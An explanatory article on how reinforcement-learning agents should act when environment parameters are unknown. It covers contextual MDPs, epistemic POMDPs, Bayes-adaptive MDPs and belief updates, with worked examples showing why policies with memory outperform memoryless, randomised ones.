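# Generalisation to unseen environments when environment parameters are uncertain

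## What does it mean for an environment's parameters to be uncertain?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn it reward. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a controller for a heating system. Its environment is whatever responds to its actions. An environment's parameters are the properties that determine how it responds, such as the friction of a floor, the layout of a maze or the rule for awarding points. The agent often has to act without knowing these parameters. For example, engineers may train a walking robot in simulation and then put it on a floor whose friction nobody has measured. Researchers who study generalisation to unseen environments ask how an agent should behave when it doesn't know the parameters, and how to train it to behave that way.

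### When the parameters are known

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and pays out a reward, which is simply a number. Many tasks break up into episodes (one game, one lap, one attempt at a maze), after which everything starts afresh. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the model as a tuple

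$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, r, P, p_0)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that move, and $p_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

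A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy looks only at what is in front of the agent now, while a history-dependent one may use everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode. A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, and a stochastic one rolls dice. What the agent tries to make large is its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones marked down:

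$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. For tasks of fixed length, the return can also be a plain sum of the rewards. Because the return depends on chance, we measure a policy by its expected return.

In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent in a start state can take either of two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, while the second leads to the good state with probability $1-p$. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives no reward, and both lead back to the start. A policy that reaches the good state with probability $q$ on each round has an expected return of $\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.8$, always taking the first action gives an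 expected return of about 3.8, and always taking the second gives about 0.95. In general, the agent should take the first action when $p$ is above one half and the second when it is below.

This best policy needs neither memory nor dice, and the same is true far beyond the example. Every finite MDP with discounted return has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, and no policy earns more in expectation from any starting state, however much of the past it uses. The proof turns on the Bellman equation, which assigns each state a value $v(s)$:

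$$v(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr]$$

Exactly one set of values solves this equation for all states, because discounting makes each application of the right-hand side shrink the distance between any two candidate solutions. No policy can earn more than $v(s)$ from state $s$, however long its memory. $P$ and $r$ in state $s$ are the same whatever the policy has stored, so taking one step and then receiving the value $v(s')$ of the next state is worth at most $v(s)$. The same bound applies at every later step, and discounting makes the remainder vanish. A memoryless policy that picks a maximising action in every state earns exactly $v(s)$.

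Memory is useless here as long as the agent knows $p$, because the past holds no information about the future that the present state lacks. Memory becomes useful when $p$ is unknown. If the first action has led to the good state ten times in a row, $p$ is probably high, and an agent that has forgotten those rounds has lost useful evidence about $p$.

### Many environments in one model

Reasoning about an unknown $p$ requires a model that contains more than one $p$. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) provides one. It defines a set $C$ of contexts and a function that assigns each context $c$ its own MDP, with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. All the MDPs share the same states and actions, so a context is one complete setting of the environment's parameters. The environment selects a context at the start of each episode,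 and that context stays fixed until the episode ends. In the paper's motivating example, a website visitor's age, gender and device influence how the visitor clicks and stay the same throughout the visit, but the site may not know any of them.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of the whole field on a version of this model that includes a probability distribution over contexts. Hallak and colleagues deliberately did not assume one, and in their set-up an adversary could choose the contexts. An agent can be judged by its average return over contexts only if there is such a distribution. Otherwise, it has to be judged on the worst context or on each context separately.

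Parameters can affect any part of the MDP. Of the 55 benchmark environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the agent's possible starting states, 29 vary how things look, 20 vary the reward rule and 19 vary the dynamics, which include friction and mass. These numbers differ largely because designers find it easier to rearrange or repaint a scene than to build a physics engine with adjustable laws. As a result, researchers in 2021 had fewer ways to test uncertainty about dynamics than uncertainty about appearance.

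A context must stay fixed during an episode. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, objects to this requirement, correctly noting that friction changes mid-episode when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass, and that the robot's own actions drain its battery. The definition needs little change to cover these cases, because a quantity that changes during an episode can go into the state, while the law by which it changes stays fixed.

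### Ignorance and chance

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão et al., 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose mass engineers know only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, such as better measurements of the mass. The car is also subject to aleatoric uncertainty, or chance, because the same force will not produce quite the same speed each time, owing to effects too complicated to track. Measuring the mass more precisely would not change that. An MDP represents chance through its transition probabilities but assumes that those probabilities are known exactly. In the two-action example, not knowing $p$ is epistemic uncertainty. An agent that knows $p$ is 0.8 still faces aleatoric uncertainty, because it lands in the bad state one time in five.

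*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the boundary between an unknown parameter and chance depends partly on how the problem is set up. In a simulator, for example, a random seed determines every random event, so any simulated game of chance could be described as a deterministic game whose context, the seed, is unknown. Kirk and colleagues reject this description because nobody controls randomness in the real world. By their convention, a seed that generates a game level counts as context, but a seed that drives random events within the level does not.

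It is harder to say whether ignorance about a parameter should be expressed as probabilities. Badings and colleagues argue that treating a car's mass as random is unjustified without information about which masses are more likely. When that information exists, they accept that a Bayesian approach can express ignorance as probabilities. Much of the theory of acting in unknown environments requires such probabilities, which leaves open the question of where they come from.

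### Hidden states and beliefs

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent does not see the state. It receives an observation that depends on the state but may leave much of it uncertain. For example, a robot's noisy sensor may give only a rough idea of where the obstacles are. The agent can therefore keep a belief, a probability distribution over possible states given all its observations and actions so far. Each new observation shifts probability towards the states that make that observation likely. The belief summarises the history, so an agent that keeps it up to date can choose its actions from the belief alone.

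An unknown context can be treated as a part of a POMDP's state that the agent never sees and that never changes. Kirk and colleagues define a contextual MDP as a POMDP of this kind. Hallak and colleagues had resisted this because no transition links two contexts, so the enlarged state space splits into disconnected copies, and because general POMDP methods are more complex than a constant hidden parameter requires. Their objection concerns efficiency and doesn't make the translation invalid.

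An agent with a memory can use rewards to update its belief about a context it cannot observe. In a toy example from Biedenkapp, the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Such an agent starts with a fifty-fifty belief, acts once, and learns from the reward what the context is for the rest of the episode. Biedenkapp concludes that an agent ignorant of the context cannot work out which action is better, but this is true only for a memoryless policy.

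### What the designers have to train with

How much an agent can know about its environment's parameters depends on what its designers have to train it with. Sometimes they have a simulator whose parameters they can vary. They can then redraw the parameters in every training episode, which is called domain randomisation. A driving agent trained this way might practise on simulated dry, wet and icy roads, then be tested on a road whose grip it cannot see. It has trained on the whole range of conditions and lacks only the current value. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) used this method to train policies in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. In one experiment, they used a single car and varied its engine power and mass between 75 and 125 per cent of the default.

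Other designers have only a limited sample of environments. An agent trained on that sample is uncertain about the next environment and also about environments in general, because the sample is too small to show what varies and what does not. In Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, agents usually train on 200 levels of each game and are then tested on the full range that the level generator can produce. Outside games, cost often keeps the sample small. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, cite the engineering labour and hardware needed to build complex robots. They add that generalising from a few contexts is impossible without known structure. Kirk and colleagues agree, since one can easily invent a contextual MDP in which the new contexts have nothing to do with the old. An agent can therefore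 generalise only by relying on some assumption about how environments resemble one another.

An agent can have this kind of uncertainty even when it can see the new environment clearly. The cook can see the whole of the seventh kitchen and still not know how its oven behaves. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, attribute the uncertainty to not knowing how the environment behaves in contexts the agent has never encountered, whether or not it can observe those contexts.

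Other designers have only a log to work from. For example, a household's new heating controller might have to be trained entirely on last winter's record from the old thermostat. The record covers one house, and nothing about that house varies. But the old thermostat never tried certain settings, and many different houses would have produced the same record. Training on a fixed dataset is called offline reinforcement learning. Ghosh and colleagues work mainly with limited samples of contexts, but they note that their theoretical results extend to the offline case because the training data there also do not determine a single MDP.

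Each case therefore calls for a different kind of extra effort. The driver can find out about this morning's road only by driving on it, even if her instructors run their machine for another year. The cook would learn more about kitchens from a few new ones than from another month in the old six. For the heating controller, someone has to try the untested settings, because going over the same log again adds no facts about them.

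### What a test measures

Zero-shot generalisation means performance in a new environment with no further training. As Kirk and colleagues define it, the score is the expected return in a single episode, averaged over the test contexts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{test}}\bigl[R(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\bigr]$$

where $R(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the MDP that belongs to context $c$. The experimenters in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), to take a typical case, sampled 1,000 grid layouts for testing, gave each trained policy one episode in each, and counted how many it solved. The term "zero-shot" misleads people into thinking that the policy may not adapt. It may, within the episode. A robot can try the floor with its first few steps and walk differently afterwards, but those first steps count towards its score.

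The alternative is to let the agent have several episodes in the same new environment. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) covers methods that train over many environments so that a policy adapts quickly in a new one, and gives the example of a robot chef learning its way around a customer's kitchen. The survey's general score adds up the returns from episode $K$ onwards. If $K$ is zero, every episode counts. If $K$ is larger, the early episodes don't count, and a good agent will use them to take risks it would otherwise avoid. The right choice of $K$ depends on whether the customer bears the loss from early mistakes, such as broken plates.

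The choice of performance measure also matters. Hallak and colleagues compare their agent with one that knows the context from the start. In every episode, their agent is certain to lose some return before it identifies the context, so its total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes, however well it learns. A fairer comparison, which they mention but do not pursue, would be with the best agent that also starts without knowing the context. Another common measure is the gap between training return and test return. Kirk and colleagues treat it as secondary because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

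Finally, test environments may come from the same distribution as the training environments, as in Procgen, or from outside it. Experimenters who control the parameters can more precisely distinguish interpolation, which tests values inside the training range, from extrapolation, which tests values beyond it. An intermediate case tests new combinations of familiar values. For example, an agent trained on light cars with weak engines and heavy cars with strong engines might be tested on a light car with a strong engine.

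Grooten and colleagues ran a demanding test of generalisation outside the training range. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual they were, trained on the most ordinary 80 per cent and tested on the rest. At the Nürburgring, a policy that saw only its current observations completed a lap with 96 per cent of the training cars and 82 per cent of the unusual ones. Another policy, which also received the car's parameters in both training and testing, completed a lap there with 90 per cent of the unusual cars. On the other two tracks, it did worse than the policy without the parameters. It scored 91 against 95 per cent at Grand Valley, and 85 against 100 per cent at Catalunya. These are averages over only three training runs, but they suggest that not knowing the parameters is only part of the agent's difficulty outside the training range, because it can be given an unusual car's exact parameters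 without having learned how such values affect driving.

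## How do many possible environments become one partially observable environment?

Kirk and colleagues include an unknown context in the hidden part of a POMDP's state. Ghosh and colleagues do the same with everything about the environment that remains uncertain after training, and call the resulting model the epistemic POMDP.

### Putting the environment into the state

The designers start from a prior $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M})$, which assigns a probability to each MDP $\mathcal{M}$ that the environment might be. Training supplies evidence $\mathcal{D}$, such as the floors a robot practised on and what happened there. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the evidence into a posterior $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$, the probability of each environment given the evidence.

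A state of the epistemic POMDP is a pair $(\mathcal{M}, s)$, made up of the environment the agent is in and its ordinary state there. The agent observes only $s$. At the start of each episode, chance picks an environment from the posterior and then a starting state from that environment's own starting distribution $\rho_{\mathcal{M}}$, so the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s_0)$ has probability $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})\,\rho_{\mathcal{M}}(s_0)$. After that, the transitions and rewards are

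$$T^{\text{po}}\bigl((\mathcal{M}',s')\mid(\mathcal{M},s),a\bigr)=\delta(\mathcal{M}'=\mathcal{M})\,T_{\mathcal{M}}(s'\mid s,a)$$

$$r^{\text{po}}\bigl((\mathcal{M},s),a\bigr)=r_{\mathcal{M}}(s,a)$$

Here $T_{\mathcal{M}}(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ in environment $\mathcal{M}$, and $r_{\mathcal{M}}(s,a)$ is the reward in that environment. The factor $\delta$ equals 1 if the environment stays the same and 0 if it changes. The agent therefore has the same transitions and rewards as in $\mathcal{M}$, and $\mathcal{M}$ never changes within an episode.

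Past steps carry information about the environment because it stays fixed. Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.8 at each step on an icy floor and 0.2 on a dry one, and the two floors are equally likely. If the floor were redrawn at random at every step, the robot would slip with probability 0.5 regardless of what had happened before, and two slips in a row would have probability 0.25. The model would then reduce to an ordinary MDP with averaged transition probabilities. With a fixed floor, two slips in a row have probability $0.5\times0.64+0.5\times0.04=0.34$, because the first slip is evidence of ice.

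Researchers face the same choice when they train a policy inside learned models of an environment. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) train 100 such models on a fixed dataset and use a single model throughout each simulated run. A common family of earlier methods switches models at random from step to step, which destroys the clues a policy could use to work out which model it is in.

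### Why its return equals the test return

The epistemic POMDP is useful because a policy's expected return in it equals the policy's expected return at test time. Ghosh and colleagues prove this in Proposition 5.1.

Take any policy $\pi$ that chooses its actions from what it observes. If the real environment is $\mathcal{M}$, the expected test return is $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$. The experimenters do not know $\mathcal{M}$, but they have the evidence $\mathcal{D}$. Given that evidence, the expected test return is an average over the candidates:

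$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\mid\mathcal{D}\bigr]=\sum_{\mathcal{M}}\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})\,J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$$

Now run the same policy in the epistemic POMDP, and suppose that chance has picked $\mathcal{M}$. Writing $h_t$ for everything the agent has observed up to step $t$, a given sequence of states and actions has probability

$$\rho_{\mathcal{M}}(s_0)\,\pi(a_0\mid h_0)\,T_{\mathcal{M}}(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi(a_1\mid h_1)\,T_{\mathcal{M}}(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\cdots$$

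These factors and the rewards are the same as when the policy acts in $\mathcal{M}$ at test time, so the expected return, given that $\mathcal{M}$ is drawn, is $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$. $\mathcal{M}$ is drawn with probability $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$, so averaging over the draws gives the same sum as before. Since the two scores agree for every policy, the best policy in the POMDP also has the highest expected test return, so it is Bayes-optimal.

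The proposition assumes that the prior is well specified, meaning that the true environment is drawn from $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M})$ and the evidence comes from that environment. Otherwise the posterior gives the wrong weights for the expected test return. Suppose a brisk gait earns 10 on a dry floor and nothing on ice, while a cautious gait earns 6 on either. If the prior gives the two floors equal probability, the brisk gait has an expected return of 5 in the POMDP, so the cautious gait looks better. But if only one floor in ten is icy, the brisk gait is actually better, earning 9 on average.

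Benchmarks rarely meet this condition literally. Each Procgen game has one level generator, and nobody drew that generator from a distribution over generators. In a monograph on controlling processes with unknown transition laws, van Hee (1978) interprets the prior more modestly, as weights that express how important each parameter value is to the decision maker. The weighted average then defines what the designers want, and a policy that maximises it is still the right one for them, but its score in the POMDP no longer forecasts its score at test time.

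### Updating the belief

In the epistemic POMDP, the agent's belief $b(m)$ is the probability it gives to each candidate environment $m$. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, write out the update for a finite list of candidates. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$, its new belief is

$$b'(m)\;\propto\; b(m)\times T_m(s'\mid s,a)\times R_m(r\mid s,a)$$

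where $R_m(r\mid s,a)$ is the probability of that reward in candidate $m$. The sign $\propto$ means that the agent divides the results by their total, so that they add up to 1. The probability with which the policy chose $a$ does not appear, because it is the same for every candidate and cancels. So the agent learns from the consequences of its actions and learns nothing from having chosen them. The formula multiplies two separate probabilities because Kwon and colleagues let the next state and the reward vary independently once $s$ and $a$ are given. If the reward depends on where the agent lands, the joint probability of the two takes the place of the product.

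The robot starts with a belief of 0.50 that the floor is ice. After one slip, ice has weight $0.5\times0.8=0.40$ and dry floor has weight $0.5\times0.2=0.10$, so the belief in ice becomes $0.40/0.50=0.80$. A second slip gives weights of 0.64 and 0.04, which raises the belief to 0.94. If the robot instead keeps its footing on the step after the first slip, the weights $0.8\times0.2$ and $0.2\times0.8$ are equal, so the belief returns to 0.50.

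Each slip multiplies the odds of ice by four and each firm step divides them by four. The belief therefore depends only on the number of slips minus the number of firm steps, so the robot can forget the order in which they happened. Ten steps can produce 1,024 different sequences but only eleven different beliefs. Statisticians call a summary like this, which loses nothing relevant, a sufficient statistic.

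### A fully observed problem again

An agent that knows the list of candidate environments can calculate its belief exactly. If we include the belief $b$ in the state along with $s$, no part of the new state is hidden. The pair $(s,b)$ is called a hyperstate, and the model whose states are hyperstates is the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP).

To see how it moves, take a robot with a belief of 0.50 in ice. If it walks, it slips with probability one half and its belief rises to 0.80, and otherwise its belief falls to 0.20. In general, the probability of the next state and reward is an average over the candidates,

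$$P(s',r\mid s,b,a)=\sum_m b(m)\,T_m(s'\mid s,a)\,R_m(r\mid s,a)$$

and the next belief $b'$ then follows by the update rule, with no further element of chance. The Bellman equation has the same form as for any other MDP:

$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\sum_{s',\,r}P(s',r\mid s,b,a)\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma\,V^*(s',b')\,\bigr]$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this equation for the simpler case where the agent knows the reward rule and only the transitions are uncertain.

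The equation accounts for what the agent will learn from an action because $b'$ appears on the right-hand side. Suppose the robot has two steps left, and ignore discounting. Walking gives a reward of 1 for a firm step and −1 for a slip, while standing still gives no reward and no information. At even odds, the first step of walking has an expected reward of zero, the same as standing still. But if that step is firm, the belief in ice falls to 0.20, the chance of slipping next time is 0.32, and a second step has an expected reward of 0.36. If the robot slips, it can stand still and avoid any further loss. Walking first therefore has an expected total reward of $0.5\times0.36=0.18$, all of it due to the information gained from the first step.

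A robot that knew which floor it was on would do even better. It would walk both steps on a dry floor, for an expected reward of 1.2, and stand still on ice, for an average of 0.6 across the two floors. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, note that the Bayes-optimal policy generally earns less reward than the best policy for known parameters, since it may have to use some of its actions to learn the parameters.

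In a BAMDP, the next hyperstate depends only on the present hyperstate and the action. The Bellman equation argument from the previous section therefore applies here too, as long as rewards are bounded and the agent has finitely many actions. It shows that some optimal policy is deterministic and needs no memory beyond $(s,b)$. The same policy looks history-dependent to an observer who sees only $s$.

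The BAMDP has a much larger state space than the original problem. Even a belief over just two floors can be any number between 0 and 1, so the BAMDP can have infinitely many states when the original problem has only a few. Van Hee points out that a planner can still approximate the solution by looking $n$ steps ahead, because a finite problem has only finitely many paths of that length. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues say that converting a POMDP to an MDP over beliefs brings no computational advantage. Its benefit is that theorems and methods for MDPs become applicable.

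### An old idea with several names

Researchers used this reformulation long before they studied how trained agents generalise. Van Hee credits Richard Bellman, who noticed in 1961 that a problem with unknown transition probabilities becomes one with known probabilities if each state also includes a distribution over the parameters. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues recount that control theorists were working on the same difficulty at about that time, under the name dual control.

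In an early book on the subject, *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), Martin studied how to solve the enlarged problem by successive approximation. According to van Hee, even Martin's examples with two states and two actions took a great deal of computing. In 1970, Hinderer gave the first systematic proof that the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original, for countable sets of states and actions. Rieder then extended it to more general spaces.

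Duff's doctoral thesis of 2002 developed computational procedures for Bayes-adaptive MDPs, and later authors usually cite it for the model. In the version that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues present, states and actions are finite, the agent knows the reward rule, and any transition probabilities are possible. The agent cannot list all of these candidates, so it keeps a table of counts $\phi_{s,a,s'}$, which start at values that express the prior. Its estimate of the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ is

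$$\frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}}$$

and after each move it adds 1 to the matching count. (The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the standard prior for unknown probabilities that must sum to 1.)

Suppose a robot doesn't know how slippery a floor is and starts with one count for slipping and one for stepping firmly, which puts the chance of a slip at 1/2. After a slip, its estimate rises to 2/3. A firm step then brings the estimate back to 1/2, but the counts are now two and two, so another slip would raise it only to 3/5. In the earlier example with only two candidate floors, a slip and a firm step cancelled completely. Here they leave the estimate unchanged but make the belief behind it firmer, so a hyperstate has to contain the whole belief.

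Later authors use the name BAMDP more broadly. In *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for instance, the belief covers the reward function as well as the transitions.

A latent MDP, as Kwon and colleagues define it, has a finite list of $M$ MDPs with the same states and actions, and a weight $w_m$ for each. At the start of every episode, chance selects one of them with probability $w_m$ and does not reveal which. The agent acts for $H$ steps and tries to maximise

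$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_m\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Bigr]$$

The agent already has some evidence before its first action, because its starting state may be more likely in some of the MDPs than in others. Here the weights are facts about the world, such as the share of floors that are icy, and an MDP is drawn anew for each episode. Kwon and colleagues list several earlier names for the model, including hidden-model MDP, concurrent MDP and contextual MDP. The name contextual MDP fits loosely, since Hallak and colleagues assumed no distribution over contexts. So does multi-environment MDP, which has a hidden list of candidates but no prior over it.

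In an epistemic POMDP, by contrast, the probabilities describe what the designers still do not know after training. Epistemic POMDPs and BAMDPs lead to the same best policies if they start from the same belief, and Ni and colleagues use the two names interchangeably. However, the state of an epistemic POMDP includes the hidden environment, while the state of a BAMDP includes a belief about the environment, which the agent can see. Most work on BAMDPs concerns an agent that starts from a prior and learns as it acts, perhaps for a very long time. Ghosh and colleagues instead start from the posterior after training and judge the policy on a single test episode.

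### Each candidate is a whole family of contexts

In the epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues, each candidate $\mathcal{M}$ for the hidden environment is an entire contextual MDP, with all its contexts. The current context, for example the particular game level that the agent has been given, is part of the state $s$, which the agent observes.

In the paper's simplest example, an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name the type of garment, guessing again until it is right. The context is the picture. A candidate environment is a rule that assigns a label to every picture, including those the agent has never seen. The training pictures eliminate many of these rules, but the remaining rules still disagree about new pictures. In a test episode, the agent can see the picture fully but does not know which rule applies to it.

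If each candidate were a single training picture, the agent would have nothing to infer, because it could recognise the picture and recall its label. The model would also contain no new pictures. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this in their Procgen experiments by making each candidate a collection of levels. They resample the training levels to approximate a draw from the posterior, and each episode then uses one level from the resulting collection.

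In other tasks the context is also hidden. For example, a robot that cannot measure friction must infer, and hold a belief over, both how friction affects walking in general and how much friction there is today.

### Uncertainty that more data would not remove

Ni and colleagues distinguish their problem from meta-reinforcement learning. In meta-RL, the agent faces a series of tasks drawn from a real distribution, so uncertainty about the next task is inherent. In their problem, there is one true MDP, and the agent is uncertain about it only because the data are limited. They illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines and a dataset that contains plays of only one. The other machine has a single true payout rate, which anyone could learn by playing it.

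A delivery robot might assign even odds to ice because it visits a different building each day in a city where half the floors are icy. Another robot might assign the same odds because it works in one loading bay that nobody has inspected. On the first day, the two robots should behave identically because they have the same belief, update rule and Bellman equation.

On the second day, the delivery robot should return to a belief of 0.50 because it is on a new floor, while the robot in the loading bay should keep the belief it ended with. With a year of records, the delivery company could estimate the share of icy floors more precisely, but it still wouldn't know whether tomorrow's floor will be icy. A few dozen steps in the loading bay would be enough to make its designers almost certain whether that floor is icy. An epistemic POMDP draws a new environment for every episode, even if there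 is only one real environment. This does no harm when the test is a single episode, but if the robot in the loading bay keeps its memory from day to day, its designers should treat the whole period as one long episode.

Ni and colleagues conclude that methods from meta-RL cannot solve an epistemic POMDP without modification. They are right that a step is missing, because meta-RL assumes a supply of tasks, and designers with a single dataset have to construct a posterior before they can train a policy. But the gap is smaller than their conclusion suggests, because once designers can draw environments from the posterior, the remaining training problem has the same form as in meta-RL. Ni and colleagues themselves train a policy with memory on models drawn from their collection of 100. Meta-RL does not guarantee, however, that those models are a fair sample of what the real environment might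 be.

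## What does the best policy look like when the environment is unknown?

The robot with two steps left on a possibly icy floor should keep walking after a firm first step and stand still after a slip, even if the floor ahead looks the same in both cases, because the first step is evidence about whether the floor is icy. Ghosh and colleagues point out that Bayes-optimal policies depend on history in general for the same reason.

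### Memory makes dice unnecessary

An agent with a memory never needs to randomise. The Bellman equation for hyperstates implies this, and *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) gives the resulting policy, which puts probability 1 on an action with the highest value for the current belief.

A direct argument also shows that an agent doesn't need randomness to maximise its expected return. Suppose it rolls dice at various points in an episode. It could roll them all beforehand and write down the results without changing its expected return. Each possible list of results turns the agent's policy into a deterministic one, and the random policy's expected return is the average of the expected returns of these deterministic policies. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so at least one of the deterministic policies does as well as the random one.

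The argument fails for a memoryless agent. If it rolls a die each time it sees the same picture, the list might read "shirt, coat, shirt". The agent can't follow that list because it doesn't know how many times it has already rolled. It therefore needs dice to vary its action in a situation that looks the same every time.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how much this can matter. In their example, two states look identical. In each state, one action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The two actions swap roles between the states. A deterministic memoryless policy can at best receive $R$ once and then $-R$ at every later step. With $R=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, that gives a return of −8. Tossing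 a coin at every step gives 0 on average. Alternating between the two actions gives at least 8, because the agent receives $-R$ at most once, on the first step. The gaps between these returns grow in proportion to $R$, so they have no upper limit. To alternate, the agent only has to know whether the step number is odd or even, but Singh and colleagues count even this as memory.

### Guessing with and without a memory

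The hidden state in that example changes from step to step, but in the clothing task of Ghosh and colleagues it stays fixed, as an unknown environment does. The agent guesses a garment's label, loses 1 point for each wrong guess, and ends the episode by guessing correctly. Suppose that after training it gives the labels "shirt", "coat" and "dress" probabilities of 36/49, 9/49 and 4/49, or about 73, 18 and 8 per cent.

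An agent with a memory should never repeat a wrong label, so it only has to choose an order. If it tries label $y$ in position $T_y$, it makes $T_y-1$ wrong guesses whenever $y$ is right, and the expected number of wrong guesses is

$$\sum_y p_y\,(T_y-1)$$

If a less likely label comes before a more likely one, swapping the two lowers this sum by the difference in their probabilities times the distance between their positions. The best order therefore runs from most to least likely. Ghosh and colleagues call this a process of elimination. For the three garments, it makes an average of $(9\times1+4\times2)/49=17/49$, or about 0.35, wrong guesses. The agent needs no memory beyond a step counter, because the episode continues only if every earlier guess was wrong.

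A memoryless agent has to use the same probabilities $q_y$ for every guess. If $y$ is the right label, each guess succeeds with probability $q_y$, so the agent needs $1/q_y$ guesses on average, including the successful one. Its expected number of wrong guesses is

$$\sum_y p_y\left(\frac{1}{q_y}-1\right),\qquad \sum_y q_y=1$$

Raising $q_y$ by a small amount $\delta$ saves about $\delta\,p_y/q_y^2$ guesses. At the minimum this saving must be the same for every label, or the agent could gain by shifting some probability from one label to another. So $q_y^2$ is proportional to $p_y$, which gives the square-root rule:

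$$q_y=\frac{\sqrt{p_y}}{\sum_z\sqrt{p_z}}$$

The rule minimises the expected number of wrong guesses because the sum is convex in the $q_y$, and the minimum is $\bigl(\sum_y\sqrt{p_y}\bigr)^2-1$. The square roots here are 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7, so the agent should say "shirt" with probability 6/11, "coat" with probability 3/11 and "dress" with probability 2/11. It then makes $121/49-1=72/49$, or about 1.47, wrong guesses on average.

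| Policy | Wrong guesses if shirt | If coat | If dress | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination (with memory) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Square-root rule | 0.83 | 2.67 | 4.5 | 1.47 |
| Uniform guessing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Matching the probabilities | 0.36 | 4.44 | 11.25 | 2 |
| Always "shirt", at most 20 guesses | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5.3 |

Without a limit on the number of guesses, always saying "shirt" would have an infinite expected cost. The figures for the other policies assume no limit. A limit of 20 would reduce the cost of matching to about 1.8 and hardly change the other figures.

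Guessing labels in proportion to their probabilities does no better than guessing uniformly at random, since the expected number of guesses, $\sum_y p_y/p_y$, is the number of labels. An agent that guesses this way finds shirts quickly but, on the rare occasions when the answer is "dress", wastes many guesses repeating "shirt". Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, found the same thing in security screening. Selecting people for extra checks in proportion to their prior probability of guilt finds the culprit no faster than selecting them uniformly at random, and square-root sampling is best. In information theory, *Are Guessing, Source Coding and Tasks Partitioning Birds of A Feather?* credits Sundaresan with deriving the square-root rule for a guesser whose guesses are independent.

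*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) derives the square-root rule for an agent that tries whole sequences of actions until one succeeds. Its example is a physician who prescribes one medicine after another until the patient recovers. Elimination fits this example better, because a physician who keeps notes would rule out medicines that had already failed. The square-root rule is right for a physician who doesn't remember which medicines the patient has tried.

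How much a memoryless agent should randomise also depends on how much later guesses count. If only the first guess counts, as in ordinary image classification, the agent should always name the most likely label. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the benefit of raising $q_y$ becomes proportional to $p_y/(1-\gamma+\gamma q_y)^2$. For the three garments, always saying "shirt" is the best memoryless policy up to $\gamma=0.5$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the best probabilities are about 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13, close to the undiscounted 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. Elimination tries the labels in the same order for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

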